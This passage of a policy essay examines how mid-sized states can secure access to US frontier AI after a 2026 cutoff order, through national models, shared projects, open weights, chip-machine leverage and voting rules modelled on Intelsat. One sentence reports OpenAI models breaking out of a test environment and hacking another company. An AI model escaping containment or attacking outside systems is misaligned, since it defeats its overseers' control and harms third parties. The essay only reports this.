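The effect is hard to observe because governments seldom announce that they gave way out of fear. The EU signed Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, in late June, while allies were still cut off from Mythos 5. France had at first opposed joining. The timing fits the argument but does not prove it, since the agreement also offered Europe protection against Chinese pressure. Brookings also cites a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that would have told partners they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives"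 whose expectations conflicted with its own. Reuters could not establish whether anyone would send it. Regnier, however, said in July that European legislation was "not up for negotiation", while the EU was still waiting for Mythos.

### What a cutoff costs the supplier

The main counterargument is that suppliers would hurt themselves by cutting off access. Leicht, writing before the June order, argued that a complete cutoff would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. RUSI expects restrictions to push countries to build their own models or use Chinese open-weight ones, and notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Suppliers know that customers worry about losing access. In 2025 Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe.

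Such costs have not always prevented a cutoff. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles, even though Turkish companies made more than 900 parts for the aircraft and the Pentagon estimated that moving that work would cost $500 million to $600 million. In June 2026 the United States cut off its allies over a suspected weakness in a model's safeguards, although it had no apparent quarrel with those allies. The commercial damage may have helped to end the order within three weeks, though the safeguards and promises that Anthropic offered must have mattered too.

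Most of the immediate cost also fell on Anthropic, which opposed the decision but complied within hours and lost sales of its two newest models. Microsoft's promise has a similar weakness, because a hosted service can stop in seconds, months before a court case ends.

The next cutoff could do less harm to the United States itself. American customers lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners, and losing it gave them a reason to press for its return. Two weeks later the government had a list of approved American organisations. If suppliers learn to verify nationality reliably, an order can spare domestic customers, and allies will no longer benefit from those customers' pressure to restore access.

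Leicht also warns that an exporter could slow the service or raise its price, rather than cut it off, and blame a shortage of computing power. The customer would struggle to show that the shortage was an excuse. This would harm the exporter much less than an open breach.

### A national model

National models are attractive because a government that owns a model and the computers it runs on can decide who uses it, keep its data at home and ignore orders from a foreign commerce department. After the June order, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Babcock announced plans for what they called Britain's first "fully sovereign" frontier model. In Japan, 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, which is developing models for robots and industry.

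Building a national model is expensive, and the country has to keep spending to stay competitive. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the cost of a leading training run would rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of a leading computer cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. A national developer would have to keep up with companies that earn revenue worldwide. Leicht fears that governments would protect a weak national model by making their own agencies use it, and would keep funding it for years because admitting failure would be embarrassing.

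Japan would still depend on the United States, because Noetra's planned cluster needs about 27,500 processors from the American company Nvidia, and the US government could block their sale. Once installed, however, the processors would keep running without anyone's daily permission, so a cutoff would take years to have an effect instead of seconds. Critics who dismiss national models because they use American chips overlook this advantage.

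### A model shared among mid-sized states

Abecassis and colleagues propose that mid-sized states build frontier models together. Training costs the same however many people later use the model, so partners can split the cost. Seven countries sharing a $6.6 billion training run equally would each pay about $0.94 billion. By the proposers' count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and they hope to attract many of them.

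Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey returned to the proposal in August 2026. Hatz also co-wrote the blueprint, so the two works are not independent support for the idea, but the later one puts more weight on safety. That July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into another company. A customer with guaranteed access to such a model would still have no say in how its developer trained or tested it, while members of a partnership would.

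Computing power is the largest obstacle. The blueprint puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent and the EU's at 5 per cent. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey point to distributed training, in which data centres in several countries work on the same model, but acknowledge that the newer methods have not yet worked at the largest scale and that pooling processors does not create more of them. The blueprint counted on five large European computing centres, each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. That date looks optimistic, because the European Commission only opened the competition to build such centres on 30 July 2026.

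Money and politics are obstacles too. Brookings estimates that even a narrower joint effort, focused on industrial AI, would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while European and national funds can plausibly supply only tens of billions. Governments would also compete to host the computers and the jobs. Each member would depend on the others instead of on Washington, so it would rely on its votes and the project's rules for protection. The same issue arises in joint projects that include the United States.

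### Several suppliers

Leicht thinks mid-sized countries should buy the best models from abroad and make it harder for any one supplier to hurt them. He distinguishes three risks and proposes different protection against each:

- **Rising prices or worse service:** the country avoids software that works with only one company's models, so that it can switch.
- **A squeeze on supply:** it buys computing from several places, such as the Gulf, Norway and its own data centres.
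- **A complete cutoff:** it runs the most sensitive work on secure computers at home and keeps a weaker model from a close ally in reserve. European countries might share the French company Mistral for this purpose.

Governments would negotiate the main agreements themselves, with guarantees that also covered their companies. This would cost far less than building a frontier model, but it has drawbacks. Chatham House warns that combining several suppliers takes scarce expertise and that buying from rival powers can make all of them suspicious. The customer may also have to pay for reserve capacity.

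Having a second supplier partly worked in the summer of 2026, when the EU could use OpenAI's security model while it waited for Anthropic's. But both companies were subject to the US government, and on 26 June OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 at Washington's request. Using two American suppliers protects a customer if one goes bankrupt or raises its prices, but it gives much less protection against an order from Washington. A contractual guarantee has the same limit, because the company still has to obey its government.

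A stronger guarantee would have to come from the supplier's government. Chatham House recommends agreements between states that specify when either side may suspend access. Even a promise of 90 days' notice would help, if Washington kept it, because the customer would have time to find a replacement.

### Open-weight models as a reserve

An open-weight model is useful under all three approaches. A country can build its national model on one, a partnership can use one instead of starting from scratch, and a buyer of foreign services can keep one as a backup. No supplier can switch off a downloaded copy, so it suits work such as translation, routine programming and handling confidential records, where continuity may matter more than having the newest model.

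The gap between open-weight and closed models is now fairly small for general use. In 2025 Abecassis and colleagues put it at more than six months overall and about three months for some abilities. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, from China, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one about six. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in computer security, so open weights are a weaker substitute in the field that the June order affected most.

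Some open-weight models also have legal restrictions. The licence for Meta's Llama, for instance, prohibits most military uses. A larger worry is that developers may stop releasing weights. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to oppose these releases as models become more dangerous, and Leicht doubts that China will keep giving its best models away once other countries depend on them. If releases stopped and closed models kept improving, a country relying on the last model it downloaded would fall further behind every month.

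## What the weaker partner has to bargain with

A country that cannot replace its supplier may still own something the supplier needs. In 1947 Britain had more uranium ore than it could use, while American bomb plants were running short. Today a Dutch company is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The weaker partner can use such assets to persuade the stronger one to accept limits on what it could otherwise do alone. Holding the stronger partner to those limits is harder, because its reason for accepting them may disappear once it has the ore or the machines.

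### Why a stronger partner might keep its word

The weaker partner has some bargaining power if each side holds something the other would hate to lose. In *Credible Commitments*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1983) distinguished credible threats, which one side makes alone to gain an advantage, from credible commitments, which both sides make to safeguard a relationship. Both usually involve irreversible, specialised investments. Williamson used the word "hostage" for an asset that secures such a relationship. A deposit is a simple example, because whoever breaks the agreement loses it.

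Suppose Sund has ore that Norland needs, and Norland promises technical information in return. Sund plans four quarterly shipments, each worth 10 to Norland, and each quarter's information costs Norland 4 to give. If Sund ships everything at the start, Norland can withhold the information and save 16. If each later shipment depends on the previous quarter's information, Norland saves 4 by withholding it but loses a shipment worth 10. No further shipment depends on the last quarter's information, so the arrangement works only if both sides expect the trade to continue. It also fails if Norland opens its own mine and a shipment becomes worth less than 4 to it.

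The political scientist John Ikenberry argues that a leading state does better to bind itself through joint institutions, because allies that it might dominate or abandon have cause to resist it. NATO's early history supports this only in part. Schuessler and Shifrinson (2019), in *The Shadow of Exit from NATO*, find that Eisenhower considered American troops in Europe a stopgap. In December 1953 his secretary of state, Dulles, warned of an "agonizing reappraisal" of American policy if France, West Germany and their neighbours did not merge their armies. The French parliament rejected the merger the following August, but the American troops stayed. Schuessler and Shifrinson see such threats as evidence against Ikenberry, but the episode also shows that an ally could refuse Washington without losing its protection. The troops probably stayed more because America wanted to contain the Soviet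 Union than because of any alliance rule.

In a third account, *Weaponized interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that many global networks grow unevenly, leaving a few points far better connected than the rest. A state with legal authority over such a point, and institutions able to use that authority, can gather information from it or deny others access to it, and they call denying access the chokepoint effect. They tested the idea on the internet and SWIFT, the system through which banks exchange payment messages. Their main concern is coercion by powerful states, but a small country can also contain a chokepoint.

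### The uranium bargain of 1948

The Modus Vivendi of January 1948 cancelled Britain's right of consent, but it was also a deal about ore. In July 1946 Britain and the United States had agreed to divide new supplies equally. Because Britain's atomic programme was still small, ore piled up there until the country had about 3,200 tons. An official of the American Atomic Energy Commission told senators that some of the Commission's operations would have had to close without the new arrangement, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1948* (1976).

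The United States wanted the ore and an end to the consent clause. Robert Lovett, the State Department's second-ranking official, told two senators that the clause partly reflected Britain's fear of reprisals if the Americans used the bomb in Europe. One of the senators, Arthur Vandenberg, warned that he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the talks failed, according to *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)*. The threat was serious because Britain was in a financial crisis and hoped for money from the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Europe.

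Lovett chose not to use aid to put pressure on the British. In the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947), he argued that no British government would give up uranium for a sum that made little difference to its finances. He also agreed that the Americans should not offer to link ore with information. Another official, Edmund Gullion, complained that the Atomic Energy Commission's negotiating plan gave the British no particular incentive even to keep talking.

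The British negotiators arrived with orders not to ship "a single pound" of their stock, according to Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*. The Americans changed their minds by arguing that no Western country could feel secure if a shortage of ore held up American bomb production. Under the final terms, Britain gave up:

- its right to consent to use of the bomb;
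- its share of ore from the Belgian Congo, the main source, for 1948 and 1949;
- 250 tons of ore that were already on their way to Britain;
- as much of its spare stock as the American plants turned out to need.

In return, it received:

- an exchange of information in nine areas, within the limits of American law;
- recognition that its own programme needed about 2,030 tons up to the end of 1949;
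- release from a Quebec clause that let the American president set the terms on which Britain could benefit commercially from atomic energy after the war;
- agreement that it could share some knowledge with other Commonwealth countries, such as the design of a research reactor with New Zealand.

The release from the commercial clause was a real gain for Britain, which was planning its own reactors, but the information was worth less than it seemed. Lovett told Congress that the exchange looked "heavily loaded in our favor". A few years later, Arneson reported in *Background information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* that the United States was consistently getting most of the ore but had been more restrictive with information than Britain wanted.

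Britain probably had a better option. Its stock exceeded its needs to the end of 1949 by more than 1,100 tons, so it could have kept its programme going without new ore. The Americans needed 2,547 tons a year. But a flat refusal would have endangered American aid and slowed production of the bombs that protected Britain. Britain also could not easily have traded the consent clause for a written promise of consultation, because Lovett especially wanted to end any clause that appeared to bind the United States even to consult.

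A more realistic improvement would have been to make each shipment of ore depend on the information Britain had received. The two sides already planned to compare stocks every quarter and to set aside British ore to cover any American shortfall, but nothing tied those deliveries to information. Any of the three governments could request a review after a "change of circumstances". Britain might have stretched that phrase to cover American secrecy, but it was a weak substitute for an explicit condition.

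Ore gave Britain some influence for a little longer, because the allocation covered only two years. In 1949, the two countries discussed making all the bombs in America. A New Zealand newspaper report, *Partnership In Atomic Weapons*, explained that the deal mattered to Washington because it removed a potential threat to the supply of foreign ore. Joint efforts to find new sources then greatly increased supplies for both countries, so Britain's share gave it less leverage.

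The chokepoint account fits this bargain best of the three. Britain had influence because it controlled ore that the Americans could not quickly get elsewhere. Ikenberry's account fits poorly, since the United States was using the talks to free itself from a limit on its use of the bomb. At the same time, it was preparing the aid programme that would tie it more closely to Europe.

### Protection as a lever over West Germany

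In West Germany's case, the stronger partner had more leverage. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) studied the country's pursuit of nuclear weapons from 1954 to 1969. Gerzhoy argues, against a common view, that a threatened ally will want its own bomb even under American protection, because it can never be sure that the protection will last. To stop the ally from getting one, the protector must threaten to leave and promise to stay if the ally complies. The threat works only if the ally depends heavily on its protector.

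Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds the argument convincing and cites Gerzhoy's count that 12 of 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Some of them hosted large American garrisons, so reassurance alone was not enough to prevent this.

Kennedy used the threat in 1963. That January, France vetoed Britain's entry to the European Economic Community and signed a treaty of friendship with West Germany. Kennedy feared that the two countries would form a bloc outside American influence. In February he wrote to the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that Americans who felt unwelcome in Europe might press for a return to isolationism. According to Schuessler and Shifrinson, the West Germans then weakened the treaty by adding a preamble that affirmed their loyalty to NATO.

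Threats also needed a believable promise, because an ally that expects its protection to weaken even after it gives way has less reason to give way. President Johnson later abandoned the Multilateral Force, a plan for a jointly owned NATO nuclear fleet. Miller reads the evidence as showing that this weakened the American assurances and led West Germany to consider nuclear weapons again.

Pressure could also harm a friendly government. In the autumn of 1966 Johnson refused to soften the terms on which West Germany offset the cost of American troops. Chancellor Ludwig Erhard resigned two months later, and a letter in *Germany and Berlin, 1969–1972*, a volume of American diplomatic papers, blamed the refusal. But Erhard had lost his coalition partners a month before he resigned, so the dispute was probably only one cause.

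West Germany had one asset of its own, its signature on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states renounce nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union would not ratify the treaty until West Germany signed, according to a Japanese study, *西ドイツの核不拡散条約（NPT）署名問題と米国の対応、1968-1969 年*. West Germany declined to sign when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, and that September it got its limited consultation agreement with the United States. The timing suggests that the two events were connected but does not prove it.

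The final decision also had domestic causes. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* shows a divided cabinet. Franz Josef Strauss, then a minister, called joining the treaty unthinkable, but the foreign minister, Willy Brandt, argued that better relations with the East depended on it. American pressure had narrowed West Germany's choices, but Brandt already wanted the treaty when he became chancellor, and the country signed soon afterward, in November 1969.

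The weaker partner can trade a signature only once, as Britain did with its consent right in 1948. But a partner that owns ore can deliver it in stages and stop if the other side breaks its word. The same distinction matters for what allies can offer in AI.

### Chip machines and materials

The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Huxiu's *欧洲做得出光刻机，为什么做不出与中美抗衡的大模型平台？* (2026) cites an estimate that ASML had 94 per cent of the whole market for chip-printing machines in 2025. Each EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts, including optics from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. Japan supplies specialised chemicals and precision components, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory that AI processors use.

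The industry also has an example of the security Williamson described. In 2012, when EUV was still commercially uncertain, Intel, Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC invested in ASML to help develop the technology. The customers had money at stake in ASML's success, and ASML was developing machines only a few companies could use.

It is harder for a government to use ASML against the United States. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, points out that the light source in ASML's machines comes from San Diego. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, Washington can control goods made abroad if they rely on American technology, so the United States in effect shares the Netherlands' legal authority over ASML's exports. The Dutch restricted sales to China in 2019 and 2023 under American pressure.

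The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on sales to China. If they failed, Washington would extend its rule to any machine with even one American component.

The United States also depends on ASML, so an order that stopped production would hurt American chip companies. Washington can avoid this by telling ASML which customers to refuse while its own suppliers keep receiving machines. A Dutch government trying to influence American AI policy would have to withhold machines from the companies that buy most of them, and would lose the income from those sales.

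Another problem is that if ASML refused new orders, the shortage would take years to develop, because factories would keep making chips on their existing machines. Refusing spare parts and servicing would have an effect sooner. The MATCH Act covers servicing as well as sales.

### Alone, together or once

Any country that makes an irreplaceable part can, in principle, hold up the whole supply chain. The Netherlands could therefore cause a shortage without Japan's help, but it would need help to withstand American retaliation. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany acted together, the United States would have to retaliate against four important allies at once, and none of the four could quietly take over another's business.

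Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), an early-stage proposal for joint development of very advanced AI, recommends that democratic countries form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States. It suggests they could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or supply China instead. It adds that these threats might not need to be very credible if the countries asked for only modest limits on American control. That is plausible for advance notice of a cutoff, but less plausible for a veto over American models, which Washington would resist much more strongly.

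Forming the coalition would be difficult. Export control is a national power within the EU, and Washington can offer each government separate terms. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a summary of a June 2026 workshop, predicts that the United States will use bilateral deals against any independent bloc that appears to threaten its security. Each member would also have an incentive to leave early in exchange for better access.

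According to the same summary, a country might be able to use its leverage only once before suppliers and customers find alternatives. Japan's experience partly supports this. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export controls on three chipmaking materials sold to South Korea. South Korean companies then bought far less Japanese hydrogen fluoride, but continued to depend on Japan for most of their advanced photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. Japan lifted the controls in 2023. How long leverage lasts therefore depends on the product, and an EUV machine is much harder to copy than a purified gas.

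### Sites, energy and markets

Countries outside the chip industry have other assets. The Stanford summary mentions Brazil's energy and India's data, and a host can also offer land for data centres. Cutting the power to a data centre takes effect immediately, unlike refusing to supply a chipmaking machine. However, the data centre's owner can move the work elsewhere if it has spare computers there. Hosts have more leverage when electricity and computing power are scarce everywhere. Europe is poorly placed because, according to Huxiu, its electricity costs two to three times as much as America's.

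Europe's advantage is that American AI companies want its customers. The EU could restrict these companies' access to the European market or make it conditional on reliable service. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google have more than 65 per cent of Europe's cloud market, while the largest European provider has about 2 per cent. Shutting out the American companies would quickly disrupt the businesses the EU was trying to protect. A tax or a rule on government purchases would be easier to sustain, though it would put less pressure on Washington.

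Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, suggests that South Korea, Singapore and India could gain influence as intermediaries. If the United States and China cannot verify each other's AI, a technically capable third country might help certify it. This would work only while both sides trusted the intermediary, so it could hardly use its position to threaten either of them.

### What Europe got from Pax Silica

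In June 2026, while still cut off from Anthropic's newest models, Europe contributed some of these assets to Pax Silica, the American-led agreement to secure supplies of everything from raw materials to AI hardware. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, announced that the Netherlands was joining while he was in Washington to lobby against the MATCH Act, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026).

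The Dutch expected more research cooperation and investment, and gained another forum for their objections. They did not get the bill withdrawn. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that by early December Congress was adding it to the annual defence bill, despite Dutch and French opposition.

Joining also did not secure reliable access to models. Washington lifted its order within days of the European signatures, but Anthropic's new safeguards and promises better explain the reversal. On 7 July the European Commission acknowledged that non-transparent processes often determined whether Europeans could use the most advanced systems, according to Sevenard and Cook (2026) in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*.

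Europe might have asked for a more explicit exchange, such as priority for American chip companies on new machines as long as Washington gave 90 days' notice before withdrawing a model. Both sides would have had something to lose every year. Washington had some reason to agree. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* argues that allied technology multiplies America's advantage in AI, especially in chip manufacturing, where the United States is weak. But Europe had less reason to expect such terms after showing it would join without them.

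### When leverage lasts

An asset gives the weaker partner the most leverage if the stronger partner cannot soon replace it, would quickly feel its loss, and knows that the weaker partner can bear the consequences of withholding it. Few assets meet all three conditions.

| Asset | Time needed to replace it | When its loss would hurt | Cost to the holder of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British uranium, 1948 | A few years | Within months | Weaker protection, perhaps less aid |
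| New EUV machines | Probably many years | After a year or more | Lost sales and American retaliation |
| Servicing of EUV machines | Probably years | Probably within months | The same |
| Power for a data centre | Depends on spare capacity elsewhere | At once | Lost investment |
| Access to Europe's AI market | No equal substitute | Within months | Disruption for European users |

Even a weaker partner with strong leverage can lose it if the gap in AI capability keeps growing. Suppose access to Norland's models is worth 100 to Sund, and Sund's chip machines are worth 150 to Norland. If better models make access worth 400 while the machines are still worth 150, Sund would lose much more than Norland if the two stopped cooperating. Norland may also have installed enough chips by then to manage without new machines for several years.

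Forethought counters that governments might take risks they would refuse today if they expected another country's AI to leave them powerless, which could make their threats more believable. But relying on desperate threats is dangerous, and by then the machines that matter might already have been delivered.

This favours using leverage early to obtain something that will still be valuable later, such as a promise of future access or a capability of the weaker partner's own. By September 2026, ASML had invested €1.7 billion in the French AI developer Mistral for a stake of about 11 per cent. The two companies are now developing computing capacity in Europe to train AI models, so some of the income from ASML's chipmaking machines is paying for an alternative to American suppliers.

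## Voting rights in jointly owned projects

When states own a project together, a member's share of ownership usually determines what it pays in and what it earns, but its share of the votes may be larger, smaller or zero. Neither share is enough to tell whether the member can change an outcome, because that also depends on the voting rule and on how the other votes are divided. Shareholders in a company face the same problem. ASML's 11 per cent stake in Mistral entitles it to a share of any profits but is too small to win a vote alone.

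Suppose Norland has 60 votes in a joint project, Sund has 30 and a third country, Vesterland, has 10. If a simple majority decides, Norland wins every vote, whatever the other two do. If a decision needs two-thirds, Norland has to win over one partner, and Vesterland's 10 votes are as useful to it as Sund's 30.

Voting power measures how often a member's vote decides the result. A common way to calculate it, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, is to count how many of the possible combinations of the other members' votes would make that member's vote decisive. Under the two-thirds rule, Norland's vote is decisive in three of the four combinations, and Sund's and Vesterland's are each decisive in one of four. Under a simple majority, Norland's vote is decisive in all four and the others' in none. The method assumes that every combination is equally likely, which is unrealistic for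 allies who talk to one another, so it is better suited to describing the rules than to predicting votes.

### Intelsat's first rules

In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and a group of European states founded Intelsat to own and run a worldwide communications satellite system. The United States could have built the system alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States wanted a quick success in the space race and a system that served developing countries too. It also needed other countries to build or permit ground stations.

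Each member's quota set its share of the costs and its number of votes. The negotiators based the quotas on estimated international telephone traffic, but they also counted long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American figure. Forethought puts the original American share at 60.1 per cent, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent. The treaty's annex, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists 61.0 per cent. The annex's figure fits the guarantee better, because newcomers could take up to 17 per cent of the votes. That would have reduced a share of 61.0 per cent to 50.6, but a share of 60.1 per cent to 49.9, short of a majority.

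The United States could win any ordinary vote alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including the charges for using the system, needed the American votes plus another 12.5 votes. For four of the fourteen (satellite type, budgets, large contracts and launches), the extra requirement fell to 8.5 votes if the members had not agreed after 60 days, but only for work needed to achieve basic global coverage.

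Using the annex's quotas, the European members had 30.5 votes between them, and Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5.

| Members voting against | Votes | Could they block before day 60? | Could they block after day 60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 61.0 | Yes | Yes |
| All the Europeans | 30.5 | Yes | No |
| All the Europeans except Britain | 22.1 | No | No |
| All the Europeans and Japan | 32.5 | Yes | Yes |
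| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | No |

If all the Europeans refused, the United States could get only 8.5 votes, from Canada, Australia and Japan. That was four too few at first but exactly enough after day 60. The Europeans could therefore delay the choice of satellite by two months, but to block it they needed at least one of those three countries on their side. Because the United States would need all three, Japan's 2 votes mattered as much as Canada's 3.75. The United States had insisted on including the three as a counterweight to Europe, and the match between their combined votes and the lower threshold was hardly a coincidence. Britain's 8.4 votes alone were 0.1 short of that threshold.

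New members weakened the Europeans further. They reduced the American share of the votes but gave the United States more possible partners. Once newcomers held about 4.4 per cent, they could join Canada, Australia and Japan to supply the full 12.5 votes, and a united Europe could no longer block anything alone. At the 17 per cent limit, the United States would not have needed any other founder's support.

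The allies had one safeguard on ordinary decisions, which was that the committee could not meet unless members other than the United States attended with at least 8.5 votes between them. The United States therefore needed some allies to attend, but it could still win if they all voted against it.

In practice, Forethought reports, the members made most decisions unanimously, as the treaty required them to try to do. The Americans may have preferred to bargain, or the allies may have given way when they knew they would lose, but the voting record doesn't show which. The allies also voted mostly on American proposals, because Comsat, the American company that cast the US votes, managed the system as well. It prepared the budgets, recommended the satellites and chose most of the contractors.

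Some of the allies' most useful rights did not depend on votes. They could use inventions and technical data from Intelsat's contracts, except rocket technology, without paying royalties. If competing bids were equally good, the committee had to try to spread contracts among the members roughly in line with their quotas. These terms gave European companies a way to learn the business.

### How the allies got better terms in 1973

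The 1964 treaty was explicitly temporary and required a conference on permanent terms. Those terms came into force in February 1973. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) capped each member's share of the votes at 40 per cent, however much it used the system, and divided any excess equally among the others. Over the next six years, management passed from Comsat to Intelsat's own staff under a director general.

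The United States also lost its veto. An important decision now needed the support of either four board members with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the members, whatever their share of the votes. With 40 per cent of the votes, the United States could prevent the others from reaching two-thirds. But on a board of 20, any 17 members could still pass a measure, so the United States needed three other members to join it in blocking one.

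To get a quick deal in 1964, the United States agreed to renegotiate it later. Both sides expected the American technological lead to shrink by then, which would strengthen the Europeans' position. A promise to renegotiate is valuable to a weaker partner that expects to catch up, but can be dangerous if it expects to fall further behind.

### Iran's share of Eurodif

Intelsat's members at least received the service they had paid for. In 1974 Iran, then ruled by the Shah, lent $1 billion towards a uranium enrichment plant in France. It got an indirect stake in Eurodif, which owned the plant, and the right to buy a tenth of the plant's output.

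The Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes a 1977 American report that lists the shares in Eurodif. France held 28 per cent directly, Italy 25, and Belgium and Spain 11 each. The other 25 per cent belonged to Sofidif, of which France owned 60 per cent and Iran 40. Iran therefore owned 10 per cent of Eurodif indirectly. But if Sofidif voted as its majority owner wished, France controlled 53 per cent of the votes in Eurodif while owning 43 per cent of it, and Iran had no vote it could cast against France.

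After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government repudiated its nuclear agreements with France. The law report *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (2021) describes how the French side then sought damages and tried to freeze repayments on Iran's loan. Iran later changed its mind and asked for enriched uranium. In July 1991 a settlement fell through because France rejected this request, according to French newspaper reports cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. Iran had no working nuclear power station at the time.

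The two countries settled at the end of that year. The Arms Control Association reports that Iran received $1.6 billion for its loan and interest but never received any fuel from Eurodif. Iran remained an indirect shareholder, reportedly without access to the technology or any right to take uranium. In its annual report for 2005, Areva, the French company that held the other 60 per cent of Sofidif, described Sofidif's role as taking part in Eurodif's supervisory board and receiving dividends.

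Iran broke its contracts first, and France had good reason not to supply uranium to a government it distrusted, so this was not simply a stronger partner cheating a weaker one. Still, large projects last for decades, long enough for governments to change or quarrel. Iran's ownership protected its money fairly well, since France could settle that claim with a payment, but not its uranium supply, because the plant and the uranium were in France.

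### An Intelsat for AI

In a proposal published by Forethought in January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill used Intelsat as the model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would own 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Other countries and companies could buy 23 per cent in stages. The remaining 10 per cent would go to countries that cooperated by not training frontier models.

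Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, which would be allocated by ownership. The United States would hold a majority by itself, so the other eight founders could not change the outcome of these votes. Like countries that had paid nothing, they could only try to persuade the United States.

Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so any four could block a major decision, however small their shares. The United States could also block a major decision by itself, because everyone else together would have at most 48 per cent of the votes.

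If other shareholders supplied enough votes to meet the first requirement, the founders' rule would determine the result. The other eight founders could vote in 256 different combinations. A given smaller founder's vote would be decisive in 35 of them (14 per cent), compared with 93 (36 per cent) for the United States. For countries that would own less than 2 per cent each on average, 14 per cent is a large improvement on zero.

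The value of the two-thirds vote depends on which shares count. If all 100 per cent count, the United States and the other eight founders hold only 67 per cent, barely enough. Without support from other shareholders, a decision would fail if one founder with an average share withheld its vote. But companies would have no votes, and the 10 per cent reserved for cooperating countries appears to give them money but no vote. If shares without votes are left out of the total, two-thirds is much easier to reach.

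In that case, the American 52 per cent would meet the two-thirds requirement alone as long as the voting shares totalled no more than 78 per cent. The founders hold 67 per cent, so other countries would have to buy more than 11 of the 23 per cent on sale to prevent this. If companies bought most of the 23 per cent, the other founders' votes would not affect the outcome.

The requirement that six founders agree would then be the smaller founders' only protection, but the draft treaty in the proposal's appendix omits it. The draft requires only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions, including amendments to the treaty, so an American government with two-thirds of the votes could rewrite the rules alone and leave the smaller founders with no say. The omission may be an oversight in what MacAskill calls a work in progress.

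Even the stronger version only lets those founders block decisions. The draft treats enforcement as a major decision, so the United States could use its 52 per cent to block action against its own violations. MacAskill tries to guard against this with physical safeguards, including shutdown switches and divided encryption keys. The examples of major decisions do not include starting or pausing a training run. A safety policy that needs two-thirds of the votes might cover these decisions, but otherwise the United States could make them alone.

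### Three other designs

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects the allies to have even less formal power. The United States, its allies and AI companies would jointly pay for computers and train models on them. Belfield considers decisions by consensus, one vote for each state, and votes weighted by contributions, but thinks each risks deadlock or the United States being outvoted. Belfield thinks the US government would more likely notify or consult its partners and then make the decision itself.

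The partners could still object or leave, options that Belfield calls "voice" and "exit", after the economist Albert Hirschman. Leaving would deprive the project of their money, researchers and chip supplies, so the United States would have to keep most of them reasonably content. But the main computers would probably be in the United States, under American security. A country that left could not take the models with it, so it should agree on its access to them before it invests. Belfield compares the project to the F-35 programme, from which the United States expelled Turkey in 2019.

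*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement that would stop the development of more powerful AI instead of sharing it. Every member would have to ban training runs above a set size, and smaller runs above a lower limit would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Initially, only the United States and China would sit on the executive council. They would make decisions by consensus, and each could veto decisions by the technical staff. They could invite other countries to join their discussions and see sensitive information, but not to vote.

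A smaller country might still accept these terms because each of the two powers could stop the other from loosening the limits, but it would have no such protection if both powers agreed to loosen them. The drafters expect the council may expand to include countries with particular influence over AI. A country with an asset like ASML would do better to ask for a seat before signing than to wait for an invitation.

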